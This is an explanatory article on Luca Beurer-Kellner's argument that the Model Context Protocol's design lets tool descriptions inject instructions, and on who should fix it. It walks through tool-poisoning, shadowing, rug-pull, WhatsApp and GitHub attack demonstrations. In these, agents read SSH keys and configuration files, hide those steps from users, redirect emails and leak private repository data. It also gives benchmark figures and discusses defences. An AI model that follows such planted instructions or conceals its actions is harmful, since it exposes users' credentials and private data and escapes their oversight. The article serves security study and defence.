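# Luca Beurer-Kellner on the design of the Model Context Protocol and who is responsible for its security

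## What is the Model Context Protocol, and what flaw did Luca Beurer-Kellner report in it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as code repositories, databases and email accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* names David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers as its creators. Before MCP, developers generally had to build a custom integration for each new data source. With MCP, the developer of a data source writes one program, called a server, and any application that supports the protocol can connect to it.

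Luca Beurer-Kellner is a computer scientist who studies the security of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools. He did his doctorate at ETH Zurich, where he created LMQL, a programming language for using large language models. He then became chief technology officer of Invariant Labs, a security company that ETH Zurich spun off in 2024 and that the cybersecurity firm Snyk bought in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). In April 2025, he argued that the basic design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is flawed because every server supplies unchecked text that the model reads as guidance.

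### How the protocol works

The user runs an application such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Security researchers usually call this application the client. (The MCP specification calls it the host, and keeps the word "client" for a component inside it that talks to a single server.) A server can run on the user's own machine, where the client starts it like any other program, or on someone else's machine, where the client reaches it over the internet. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes what happens between them:

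1. The client connects to each server that the user has set up and asks for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts.
3. The client merges the entries from all servers into one registry and gives it to the model. The entries become part of the model's context, the text from which it works out its next step.
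4. When the user asks for something, the model decides whether a tool would help, picks one and fills in the arguments. The client sends the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", so the user never has to name one, although it also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. To choose a tool, the model relies heavily on the descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when to use it.

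The Model Context Protocol architecture page lists as a principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. A weather server, for example, should not receive the user's email. This principle limits what a server can read, but not what it can write into the context that all the servers share after step 3.

### The two experiments of 1 April 2025

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the usual indirect form, an attacker hides the text in a web page, an email or a document and waits for an agent to read it. Beurer-Kellner looked at attacks that hide the text in a tool description instead. He and Marc Fischer, the chief executive of Invariant Labs, named this attack "tool poisoning" and published two demonstrations of it in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*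 (2025). Beurer-Kellner posted an account of the same experiments on his personal site the same day.

Both demonstrations used Cursor. For the first, Beurer-Kellner built a server with a single tool that adds two numbers. The tool also accepted a free-text note with no evident purpose. In the tool's description, he instructed the agent to read Cursor's MCP configuration file before each use and copy the contents into the note, claiming that the tool would otherwise fail. That file often holds the credentials for the user's other servers. He also asked for an SSH key file, which developers use to log in to remote machines. Finally, he told the agent not to mention the files and to conceal the step by explaining how addition works.

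The agent did all of this when the user asked for a simple sum. Cursor showed the user a dialog to confirm the tool call, but the dialog did not display the full note.

The two accounts differ on which SSH key the description names. In the company's report, it is the private key, which its owner must keep secret. In the code in Beurer-Kellner's personal post, it is the public key, which people share freely, although his prose a few lines later refers to the private one. If he ran the code as posted, the stolen key was harmless. The demonstration does not depend on the key, because the configuration file was sensitive in either version.

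In the second experiment, Cursor was connected to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with another bogus addition tool. The addition tool's description claimed that the email tool had a technical problem and that all messages must therefore go to a certain address, which belonged to the attacker. The agent then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had specified a different recipient, without needing to call the addition tool. Invariant Labs used the name "tool shadowing" for this variant, in which a description from one server changes how the agent uses a tool from another. In the interaction log, the changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the call to the email tool.

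(The term has drifted since. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, uses "tool shadowing" for malicious tools that pass themselves off as legitimate ones, which is a different attack.)

These are single demonstrations. Neither account gives a success rate or a number of attempts, and neither names the model running inside Cursor. They show only that the attack was possible in a popular client in the spring of 2025. Three weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits confirmed the same weakness in *Jumping the line*. Its researchers wrote a tool description in which they claimed that the user had an unusual operating system that required a certain prefix on every command. The prefix was actually a command that opens the user's home directory to every account on the machine. The clients and models they tested, including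 Claude Desktop, added it to commands they ran through other tools.

### Why he calls it a design fault

Beurer-Kellner attributes the results of the experiments to how MCP handles tool descriptions, not to a bug in Cursor or a weakness of one model. He argues that developers treat these descriptions as "passive metadata". In practice, a description goes straight into the prompt, where the model can take any sentence in it as an instruction. Most clients also join the descriptions from all servers into one prompt, so a sentence from one server can affect everything the agent does. In its notification, Invariant Labs concludes that MCP places too much trust in tool descriptions and calls this a fundamental flaw.

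The wording of the Model Context Protocol specification fits this diagnosis. Even the draft current in December 2026 defines a tool's description as an optional "human-readable" field, although its most important reader is the model. The draft requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, a separate field about how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. Its definition of the description field includes no such warning.

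In April 2025, in the Hacker News discussion *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a commenter proposed roughly that the model should learn to ignore instructions from anyone except the user. Beurer-Kellner replied that this would work in an ideal setting but conflicts with what people want from agents. If a user asks an agent to install a software library, the agent has to open the library's documentation and follow the steps there, so some outside text must count as instruction. The commenter answered that the agent should treat documentation only as information about which steps lead to which goals, and must still judge whether each step serves the user.

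That is a sensible standard, but it relies entirely on the model's judgment, and tool descriptions are a hard case. A description is meant to tell the model how to use a tool, so it can legitimately include an instruction like "Call this other tool first", but attacks take the same form.

### Could a malicious server not read the keys itself?

Another participant in the discussion, posting as anaisbetts, denied that there was a vulnerability. An MCP server is a program that runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can read the user's SSH keys directly, without tricking a model into doing it. On this view, the attacks cross no security boundary, and the same complaint would apply to any package index or any code editor's extensions.

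This criticism is fair for the first experiment as Beurer-Kellner ran it. His post says that he used a small local server, and a local program could have read both files without Cursor's help. One defender in the thread mistakenly wrote that the server was remote, but the argument is sound for servers that are. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and has no access to the user's files, but the agent does. The server's operator can use a poisoned description to get the agent to fetch the files and send them over, so the attack does cross a boundary. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program with broad permissions acts for a party that lacks them.

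Beurer-Kellner instead wrote in *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* that package managers, the software people use to install programs, should vet local servers, and that remote servers are harder to verify. Isolating the servers from one another would not address the problem he had in mind, which is that an untrusted server can steer what the agent does with another server, such as one with access to a sensitive database.

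His reliance on package managers looks optimistic. He and Fischer point out in their own notification that attackers can upload malicious packages to the Python Package Index, or alter a harmless package later. A check for harmful code may also miss a harmful sentence in English.

The argument about steering is stronger, especially for remote servers. The operator of a remote weather service cannot send email from the user's account, but an agent connected to both the weather service and the mail server can. Steering adds less for a local server, which could read the mail server's credentials from the configuration file and send messages itself. There, the attacker mainly gains concealment, because the agent sends the message through the trusted tool when the user expects a message to go out, and the malicious server need not appear in the log. A server can also change its descriptions after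 the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull".

### How often the attack works on the models of 2026

*MCPTox* (2025) was the first benchmark for tool poisoning on real MCP servers, and it credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with the term "tool poisoning". It covered 45 servers and 20 agents, and the highest attack success rate was 72.8%. That figure comes from an older generation of models, and it counts the tool calls a model produced, whether or not those calls had any effect.

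Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, went further and let the tools run. In each trial an agent had access to a legitimate server, with five tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious server, whose tools contained poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's working folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and recorded anything that reached a listening server they had set up. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software set-ups, which comprised eleven agent frameworks (libraries that pass tool descriptions to a model) and one bare programming interface for comparison. In 26 of the 45 scenarios the poisoned text was in the description field. The trials ran from 22 to 24 July 2026.

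The attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 scored trials, or 22.9%. The average hides very large differences between models, as this selection of their results shows:

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
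| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The choice of framework mattered much less. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that deliberately checks descriptions. Nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Almost all the resistance came from the model, and it was somewhat erratic. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 trials, but in 4 of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

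The 22.9% success rate includes trials in which the secret was not delivered. The secret reached the listening server in 255 trials, under 3% of the total. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the only evidence is the tool call. Most of these calls (1,067) went to a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built only to record the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, and data left this way in Beurer-Kellner's first experiment, but a call could count as a success here without containing the secret. The 3% therefore probably underestimates the real harm, and the 22.9% may overestimate it.

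The low rates at the top of the table may understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, including Invariant Labs', and used the same ones on every model. They note that a model may do well partly because its training included similar attacks. An attacker who tunes a description to one model might have more success.

A second benchmark is less reassuring about some of the stronger models. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with the same surrounding software, in 3,375 trials in total. Two of its 25 attack types resemble Beurer-Kellner's experiments. Descriptions that get the agent to make needless calls before the real one, as his addition tool did, worked in 51.9% of trials on average. Descriptions that redirect or alter the values the user supplied, as in the email experiment, worked in 43.0%. This second type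 of attack never worked on Claude Opus 4.7, but it worked on GPT-5.5 in 66.7% of trials and on Gemini 3.1 every time.

GPT-5.5 does far worse here than in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. One likely reason is that sending a secret file to a strange address looks suspicious, while a changed parameter or an extra call often looks routine. The figures for single models are also rough, because each is based on 15 trials. When Birhan and colleagues repeated the same attack type on GPT-5.5 in a side study with five trials, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

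Unlike the two benchmarks, *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) varies how many servers the user has connected, which matters for Beurer-Kellner's point about steering. With one malicious server and no others, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time. With four other servers also connected, the rate rose to 78.3%, and in 72.4% of cases the attack spread to what the agent did with the other servers. The researchers also tried the simplest remedy, instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation, which cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

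## What should users see, and what should stay fixed after they approve a tool?

Tool poisoning works only if the user connects a malicious server. The tool may be harmless when people install it, which is Beurer-Kellner's reply to the common objection that nobody would install a tool with an obviously malicious description. A developer can publish a useful tool under a popular name, wait for people to adopt it, and weeks later add instructions for the model to the description. The tool still does its job, so users have no reason to look at it again.

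He and Fischer ask clients to show users the full tool description that the model reads. They also ask clients to pin servers and tools, which means recording what the user approved so that any later change needs new approval.

### How an approved tool can change

A server can return a different list of tools each time a client connects. It can also change its tools during a session and notify the client, which may then fetch the new list. This lets a server offer more tools once the user has logged in, for example. But as Beurer-Kellner notes in *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a server can also change its tools for just one user. A researcher who inspects the server could then receive a harmless tool description while the victim receives a poisoned one.

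Invariant Labs compares rug pulls to altered packages on the Python Package Index. The comparison fits local servers well, because people usually install them as packages. A user keeps the installed copy until an update replaces it, and other people can examine the same release. The comparison fits remote servers less well, because they leave no copy on the user's machine, and an operator can poison a description for an hour and then restore it.

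### The WhatsApp demonstrations

On 7 April 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer demonstrated a rug pull in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). They connected an agent to a trusted server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which had a tool that returns a random fact of the day. On the first launch, the tool's description covered only this function, so a user had nothing to object to.

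On the second launch, their server supplied a different description under the same tool name. The new description contained instructions to send every WhatsApp message to a phone number that it described as a proxy, and to attach the result of any earlier listing of the user's chats. Cursor's agent followed them when it next sent a message. It sent the data through WhatsApp and never had to call the fact tool. Invariant Labs describes the loss as the user's entire chat history, but only "when in context", meaning that an earlier request had already brought it into the conversation.

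Cursor did ask the user to confirm the message. The dialog showed a bare phone number, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list, and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The poisoned description contained an instruction to put many spaces after the greeting. These pushed the stolen messages past the right edge of the field, and Cursor did not display a scrollbar.

Cursor showed the user neither the new description, which would have revealed the plan, nor the whole message, which would have revealed the theft. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer suggest using colours or separate interface elements to mark the text that only the model would otherwise see. They concede that showing the full arguments might not expose the theft, because an attacker can tell the model to encode the stolen data so that a person would not recognise it.

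On 9 April, they added an attack that needs no malicious server. The attacker only has to know the user's phone number and send a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent lists the user's chats, it reads the message and follows it. This time, the agent in Cursor followed instructions to leak the phone numbers of people the user had recently written to.

This version took more work. The first prompt failed, and the attack worked only after the researchers made the message begin like the end of a chat record, so that the rest seemed to come from outside the list of messages. They compare this to early SQL injection, in which attackers shape their input to fit the database query around it. They suspect that models give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, partly because of how developers train the models, and that outputs are less prominent in the context.

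The April 9 attack also shows a limit of both demands. No tool description changed, and the user could have read every description without finding anything wrong. The user would have had a chance to stop the attack only by seeing the complete outgoing message.

### Pinning a description, step by step

Invariant Labs proposes that clients use a hash to detect changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and with a good function even a one-character edit gives a different one. Applied to the fact-of-the-day tool, pinning would work like this (the hash values are invented):

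1. The server supplies the description "Get a random fact of the day." The client shows it to the user, who approves it.
2. The client computes the hash of the description, `4e7a…`, and stores it with the identity of the server and the name of the tool.
3. On the second launch, the client receives the description with the WhatsApp instructions and computes its hash, `b91c…`.
4. The two values differ. The client withholds the tool from the model, shows the user the old and new text, and asks for approval again.

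The client has to compare the hashes before the model reads the new description. Invariant Labs recommends verifying the description before "executing" the tool, but that would be too late to stop this attack, because the agent never executed the fact tool.

The hash should cover the names and explanations of a tool's arguments as well as its description, because the model reads all of them. It should also cover the general instructions that some clients accept from the server. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 283 connectors (services connected to Claude or ChatGPT) began to supply such instructions between mid-May and the end of June 2026. A client that hashed only tool descriptions would not have detected any of these additions.

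A matching hash shows only that a tool's description hasn't changed. If the user approved a poisoned description, the client will keep accepting it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes hidden commands that become active only after the agent has used a tool a certain number of times. If the attacker writes that condition into the original description, the hash will still match when the commands become active.

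Strict pinning would also interrupt people often. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes, tracked 2,517 connectors over those six weeks or so and found changes in 931 of them, or 37%. It counted 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, 1,686 new tools and 664 tools with changed inputs. That is about 1.4 changes per connector, so a user with five average connectors would face about seven. A client could group changes that arrive together into one approval request, but popular connectors can change much more often than average, and PromptArmor counted 310 change events for Datadog.

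Most of these changes are probably routine. If users see a harmless edit every week, many will start to approve them without reading. Showing the difference between the old and new descriptions would help, since the WhatsApp instructions would stand out next to a one-line description. Expecting users to read every description from the start is less realistic, because the average Claude connector had 15.4 tools at the end of June 2026, so five connectors would mean about 77 descriptions.

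### Pinning a package is different from pinning a description

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer ask clients to pin both the server's version and its tools. These are separate protections, since pinning a package version keeps the same release of a local server's code on the user's machine, while pinning a tool's description prevents changes to the text the model is shown.

The WhatsApp server could have passed a check of its package version, because a server that ships with both descriptions can switch between them on the second launch without an update. Comparing hashes of the description would have exposed the switch.

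The security company Koi described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. The package let an agent send email through Postmark, an email delivery service that had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the attacker copied Postmark's public code and published it under the same name on npm, the main package index for JavaScript. The first 15 versions were clean. In September 2025, the attacker released version 1.0.16. Koi's timeline says the only change was one added line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

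By that account, the tool descriptions stayed the same, so their hashes would have matched. A better confirmation dialog would not have helped, because the server added the hidden recipient after it received the call. The user could have read every argument the agent supplied without seeing the attacker's address. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have kept the new line out, but a user who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code.

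Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over time, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But the developer uploaded this package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi gives a figure of 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 in total. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations used the package by guessing that a fifth of a week's downloads were in active use.

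A version pin also has to cover the packages a server depends on. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, an employee recounts how malware reached a Mac through a server that Cursor had launched. Attackers had poisoned litellm, a Python library the server needed. Nobody had pinned litellm's version, so the program that started the server automatically downloaded the poisoned release.

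The following table compares the two kinds of pinning, assuming that the user approved a harmless version first:

| What changes | Does a pinned package version help? | Does a pinned description help? |
|---|---|---|
| A new release has malicious code but the same description | Yes | No |
| The same release switches to a poisoned description | No | Yes |
| A remote server poisons its description | No | Yes |
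| A remote server runs new code behind the same description | No | No |
| A harmless tool returns a poisoned message | No | No |

Neither measure can solve the problem in the fourth row. The user has no copy of a remote server's code to pin, and the operator can change what happens to the data after each call without altering any text that the client receives.

### What clients show and check now

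Since July 2025, Cursor has pinned one part of the process, the command that starts a server. It made the change after Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the user's approval to the name of the server's configuration entry and ignored later changes to the command. An attacker with access to a shared code repository could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command each time the colleague opened the project.

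The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Their tests showed that any change to the entry, even an added space, now prompts the user again. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer asked for this principle, but Cursor applied it to the configuration. A server can still change its tool descriptions while the entry stays the same. If the entry's command names a package without a version, the code it runs can also change.

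In *MCP server regression*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member says that Cursor deliberately caches each server's tool list and that a full restart loads the new one. Staff do not mention asking users to approve the new list. The cache can delay a rug pull, but if a server changes its tool description on its second launch, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, restarting the client would load the changed description.

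Cursor now asks users to confirm individual tool calls less often. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that users must approve every MCP connection and then each tool call, unless they have put the tool on an allowlist, but the more detailed *Run Modes* describes a looser arrangement. Since May 2026, the recommended default has been Auto-review, in which allowlisted calls run immediately and a small AI model reviews other MCP calls. The user gets a prompt only if that model blocks a call and the agent still tries to proceed. Cursor warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. It has also deprecated the "Ask Every Time" mode, although users can get the same behavior by leaving the allowlist empty.

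An automatic reviewer might catch a long message that a person would miss because it is hidden behind spaces. But it might let a changed recipient through, since a different phone number is not suspicious in itself. Cursor does not promise on either page to show users a tool's full description.

Anthropic's *Connector verification* acknowledges that rug pulls are possible, saying of a connector's tools that the developer "can change them at any time". Claude labels connectors as verified, community or custom, depending on how far Anthropic has reviewed them. Anthropic advises users of custom connectors to watch for unexpected changes in tool behaviour and to choose "Always allow" only for servers they trust. Users can notice a change in behaviour only if it has a visible effect, such as the unfamiliar phone number in the WhatsApp demonstration.

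Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses a server from a project's shared configuration file. Anthropic says that when a connected server announces new tools, Claude Code fetches the updated list without the user having to reconnect. The instructions for these updates do not mention asking the user for approval again.

Microsoft's code editor VS Code asks users to confirm that they trust a server when it first starts and again after its configuration changes. The dialog links to the configuration, which defines how to start or reach the server. Users are unlikely to find a poisoned tool description there, because the server supplies its descriptions only after it has started. VS Code skips the trust prompt if the user starts the server directly from the configuration file.

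On macOS and Linux, VS Code users can run a local server in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. The editor then approves that server's tool calls automatically. The sandbox could stop a malicious server from sending stolen files to an address the user has not permitted. It would not prevent the WhatsApp attack, in which the poisoned text makes the agent misuse another server's tool.

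ChatGPT comes closer to pinning descriptions. According to *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, ChatGPT locks an app's tool list when the developer submits the app for review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer posting as jbrodriguez reports that ChatGPT kept the old text of a description edited after publication, even after a reinstall. According to the reply, the developer must submit a new version and publish it after approval.

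This blocks the silent change of description that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer demonstrated, but a reviewer gives the new approval, and the user may never see the description. Tool calls still go to the developer's live server, so a remote version of postmark-mcp could start copying emails while ChatGPT continued to show the model the approved description.

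## Who does he say is responsible for fixing the problem?

Beurer-Kellner does not leave the whole problem to client developers. In their April 2025 notification for Invariant Labs, he and Fischer want the flaw addressed "at the protocol, server, and client level". Until that happens, they ask users to be extremely careful with third-party servers, especially when the agent also handles sensitive data or credentials. His posts and comments from that spring divide the work roughly like this:

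| Who | What Beurer-Kellner asks of them |
|---|---|
| Protocol designers | Define what tools can do in structured fields instead of free text, and limit how servers affect one another |
| Client developers | Show full tool descriptions, pin servers and tools, accept only verified or signed sources, and control the flow of data between servers |
| Package managers | Vet servers that run on the user's machine |
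| Organisations that deploy agents | Give each agent only the access it needs, and monitor its tool calls |
| Users | Take care when connecting third-party servers |

The table leaves out server authors because the notification mentions the "server level" but gives them no specific task. A malicious author would ignore such a task anyway, but honest authors still matter because an attacker who hijacks an agent can misuse the tools their servers provide.

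Beurer-Kellner briefly sketches his ideas for protocol designers in his personal post. If a server had to declare in a fixed field that a tool sends data outside, the client could enforce a rule about such tools with ordinary code instead of relying on a model to interpret a sentence. He also raises the idea of "MCP cross-origin policies", a reference to the rules that stop a web page on one site from freely reading another site's data. An MCP version might stop an agent from passing data from a mail server to a weather server without permission.

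### What the specification already asked for

The specification in force that April, the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of 26 March, contains a warning that "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations should be considered untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server. The original Model Context Protocol (2024) specification had no such sentence, so the warning entered the standard six days before Beurer-Kellner and Fischer published.

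This makes one of their claims too strong. They wrote that MCP's security model assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, but the maintainers had told developers to assume the opposite, at least for annotations. It is unclear whether that warning also covers the ordinary description field. Its wording is broad enough to include the field, but its only example is annotations, which were introduced in the same revision.

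The Model Context Protocol specification recommends human approval of tool calls but does not formally require it, so a client that never asks for approval can claim to follow the specification. On the overview page, the maintainers wrote that hosts (their word for clients) "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But they also wrote that words like "must" have their formal meaning only in capitals, and this one is in lower case. The capitalised rule, on the tools page since 2024, is that there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a call.

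The maintainers also wrote that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and they left enforcement to implementers. One of their design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build, so the host does the difficult work, including controlling how servers interact. By that division of labour, Cursor was at fault for the email attack in Beurer-Kellner's second experiment.

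This is a reasonable answer to part of his criticism, since no message format can make Cursor display a scrollbar. But the maintainers do set some binding rules for clients. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients that connect over HTTP to reject a tool if its definition contains a malformed instruction for copying arguments into web headers. The maintainers could also have required clients to get approval again when a tool's description changes, even though they could not enforce it.

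That page belongs to the 28 July 2026 revision, which is the fifth release of the specification according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Human approval is still a SHOULD. The broader principles also changed little. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (November 2025) and a Model Context Protocol draft from 2026 both contain the same warning about descriptions and the same statement about enforcement.

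One new rule does relate to rug pulls. A server's tool list must no longer vary from one connection to the next. The list may still change over time and depend on the user's login, so a server could offer a poisoned tool to one logged-in user without breaking the rule, and an attacker has no reason to obey it anyway.

### Did the maintainers adopt integrity checks?

The Model Context Protocol has not adopted hashes or signatures for tool definitions. Neither measure appears among the July revision's changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), or in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals as of 26 November 2026.

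Proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), in which a team that builds software for governing MCP servers decided to implement it without waiting. The maintainers do not appear to have rejected it. Sharif's *MCPS* (2026) proposes an outer layer that would sign messages and protect tool definitions without changing the core protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a format in which anyone can submit a proposal, and was due to expire in September 2026.

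The lack of a published hash is a limited problem, because clients can pin descriptions without one, and a malicious server that changes its description can publish a new hash to match. The MCP Hangar team requires an administrator to approve each hash, and decided against trusting whatever hash a server first supplies. A signature would prove who wrote a description, but the author could still be malicious.

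Beurer-Kellner's idea of structured capabilities has made more progress, but it has a similar weakness. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data and whether it deals with the outside world. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use such a hint "knowing that it's not trustable". A year later, the protocol's maintainers made much the same point on its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They wrote that hints can help decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but that anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft should use network controls or a sandbox.

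Five proposals for further annotations or related features were open at that point, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. With suitable labels, a client could treat a session as tainted once a tool returns untrusted text, and then require approval for anything that might send data out. This is close to the control between servers that Beurer-Kellner wanted. The labels would work best when a trustworthy server returns somebody else's malicious text, because a malicious server could label its output falsely.

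### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", disagreed about what is at fault. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), he took the Invariant Labs attacks seriously and reproduced a simplified version of the first one. But he argued that the vulnerabilities are not inherent to MCP, because they appear whenever a model with tools can read untrusted text.

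His advice covers some of the same ground as Beurer-Kellner's, with more for server authors to do:

- Client developers should expect malicious instructions to trigger tool calls, and should let users see what is about to happen. They should also alert users when a description changes.
- Server authors should ask how much damage a malicious instruction could do through their tools. They should be especially careful with functions that run system commands.
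- Users should think about what they install and watch for dangerous combinations of tools.

He also suggested that developers treat the specification's SHOULDs on human approval as MUSTs, but admitted that he had no idea how to make tool use universally safe.

The disagreement affects who has to act, because a new revision of the protocol could remove the problem only if the protocol causes it. If Willison is right, an agent connected directly to an email service would have the same problem without any MCP server. Willison is clearly right about malicious messages and web pages. Beurer-Kellner has the stronger argument on tool descriptions, because MCP gives every connected server a standard way to add text to the model's context before the user has asked for anything. That is a design choice, even if other plugin systems could share it.

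### The GitHub case

Beurer-Kellner's next major example fitted Willison's account better than it fitted his own earlier one. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, he and Marco Milanta described an attack that needed neither a malicious server nor a poisoned description. The attack used GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with code repositories.

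Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue, such as a bug report or a request, on a public repository. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker opened an issue on the Pacman repository. It asked for more recognition for the project's author, including details about the author and a list of the author's other repositories.
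2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the malicious issue and followed it, using the user's access to read the private repositories.
4. It put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could read it there.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Like the April experiments, this demonstration has no reported success rate.

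They conclude that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching its server, because the fault is in the architecture and developers must address it "at the agent system level". In April, Beurer-Kellner had concentrated on text in tool descriptions. The WhatsApp attack of 9 April had already worked without a malicious server, and by May he was focusing on the combination of what an agent reads and what it can do. Showing and pinning descriptions, two of his main requests to client developers, would not have helped here. Only his emphasis changed, since the April notification had also called for controls on data passing between servers.

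In his note *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison described the GitHub attack as exactly the kind he had warned about. He uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that can access private data, read malicious instructions and send information out. He had worried that users would combine these abilities from several servers, but GitHub's server supplied all three.

### Was it the user's token, or GitHub's server?

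Many participants in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* thought the answer was simpler. The user had given the agent an access token (a password-like credential with set permissions) for every repository. The attack would have failed with a token limited to chosen repositories, which GitHub also offers.

Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said that "people want general agents" that they do not have to unlock one repository at a time, and that much of the industry does not follow the careful practice his critics recommend. He proposed restricting what the agent can do with the token as it works, which his company's software was built to do.

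The example rule in the Invariant Labs report allows only one repository per session. Once the agent has read the issues on the Pacman repository, the software blocks any call to a different one, so the agent never sees the private data. The user does not have to choose the repository in advance. But the rule also blocks legitimate work across two repositories, which a user of a general agent may well want. It also covers only GitHub, so it would not stop the agent from copying private data out of an email account.

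Narrow tokens are also harder to use than the critics implied. One commenter could not find a setting that covered his own repositories and excluded those of his organisations. In *SEP: Tool Resolution*, Sam Morrow of GitHub, posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), described a limitation in the protocol itself. He wanted GitHub's server to allow access to public repositories and request extra permission only for private ones. MCP's mechanism for requesting permission was too coarse for this, because the same tool handles both, and he called the problem "currently not solvable". This limitation supports Beurer-Kellner's view that protocol designers share the responsibility, although he had not raised it himself.

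Other commenters blamed GitHub's server. One, posting as kiitos, argued that it should never allow an agent to mix public and private repositories. Another asked how the server could detect that two separate tool calls were connected. That objection has become stronger since July 2026, when the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. A server could still track calls by access token, but it could not detect where one conversation ends and the next begins, as the client can.

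GitHub can still reduce the damage. A commenter suggested that its server ask for confirmation before the agent writes to a public repository, which would have given the user a chance to stop the leak. The server also has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on by March 2026, according to the MCP maintainers. That mode would have prevented the agent from opening the pull request, but it also prevents much of the work people want from a coding agent.

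In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the remote version of its server. The scanner checks tool calls involving public repositories and blocks any that contain an exposed secret, such as an access token. Users can generally override the block. The feature helps prevent a serious kind of theft, because a stolen credential can give an attacker lasting access. It would not have stopped the May attack, because a salary, a planned move and the name of a repository are not the kind of secret it looks for. GitHub acknowledges that the feature does not prevent leaks of other data, and still recommends tokens with the fewest permissions necessary.

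### Why not train the model to ignore such instructions?

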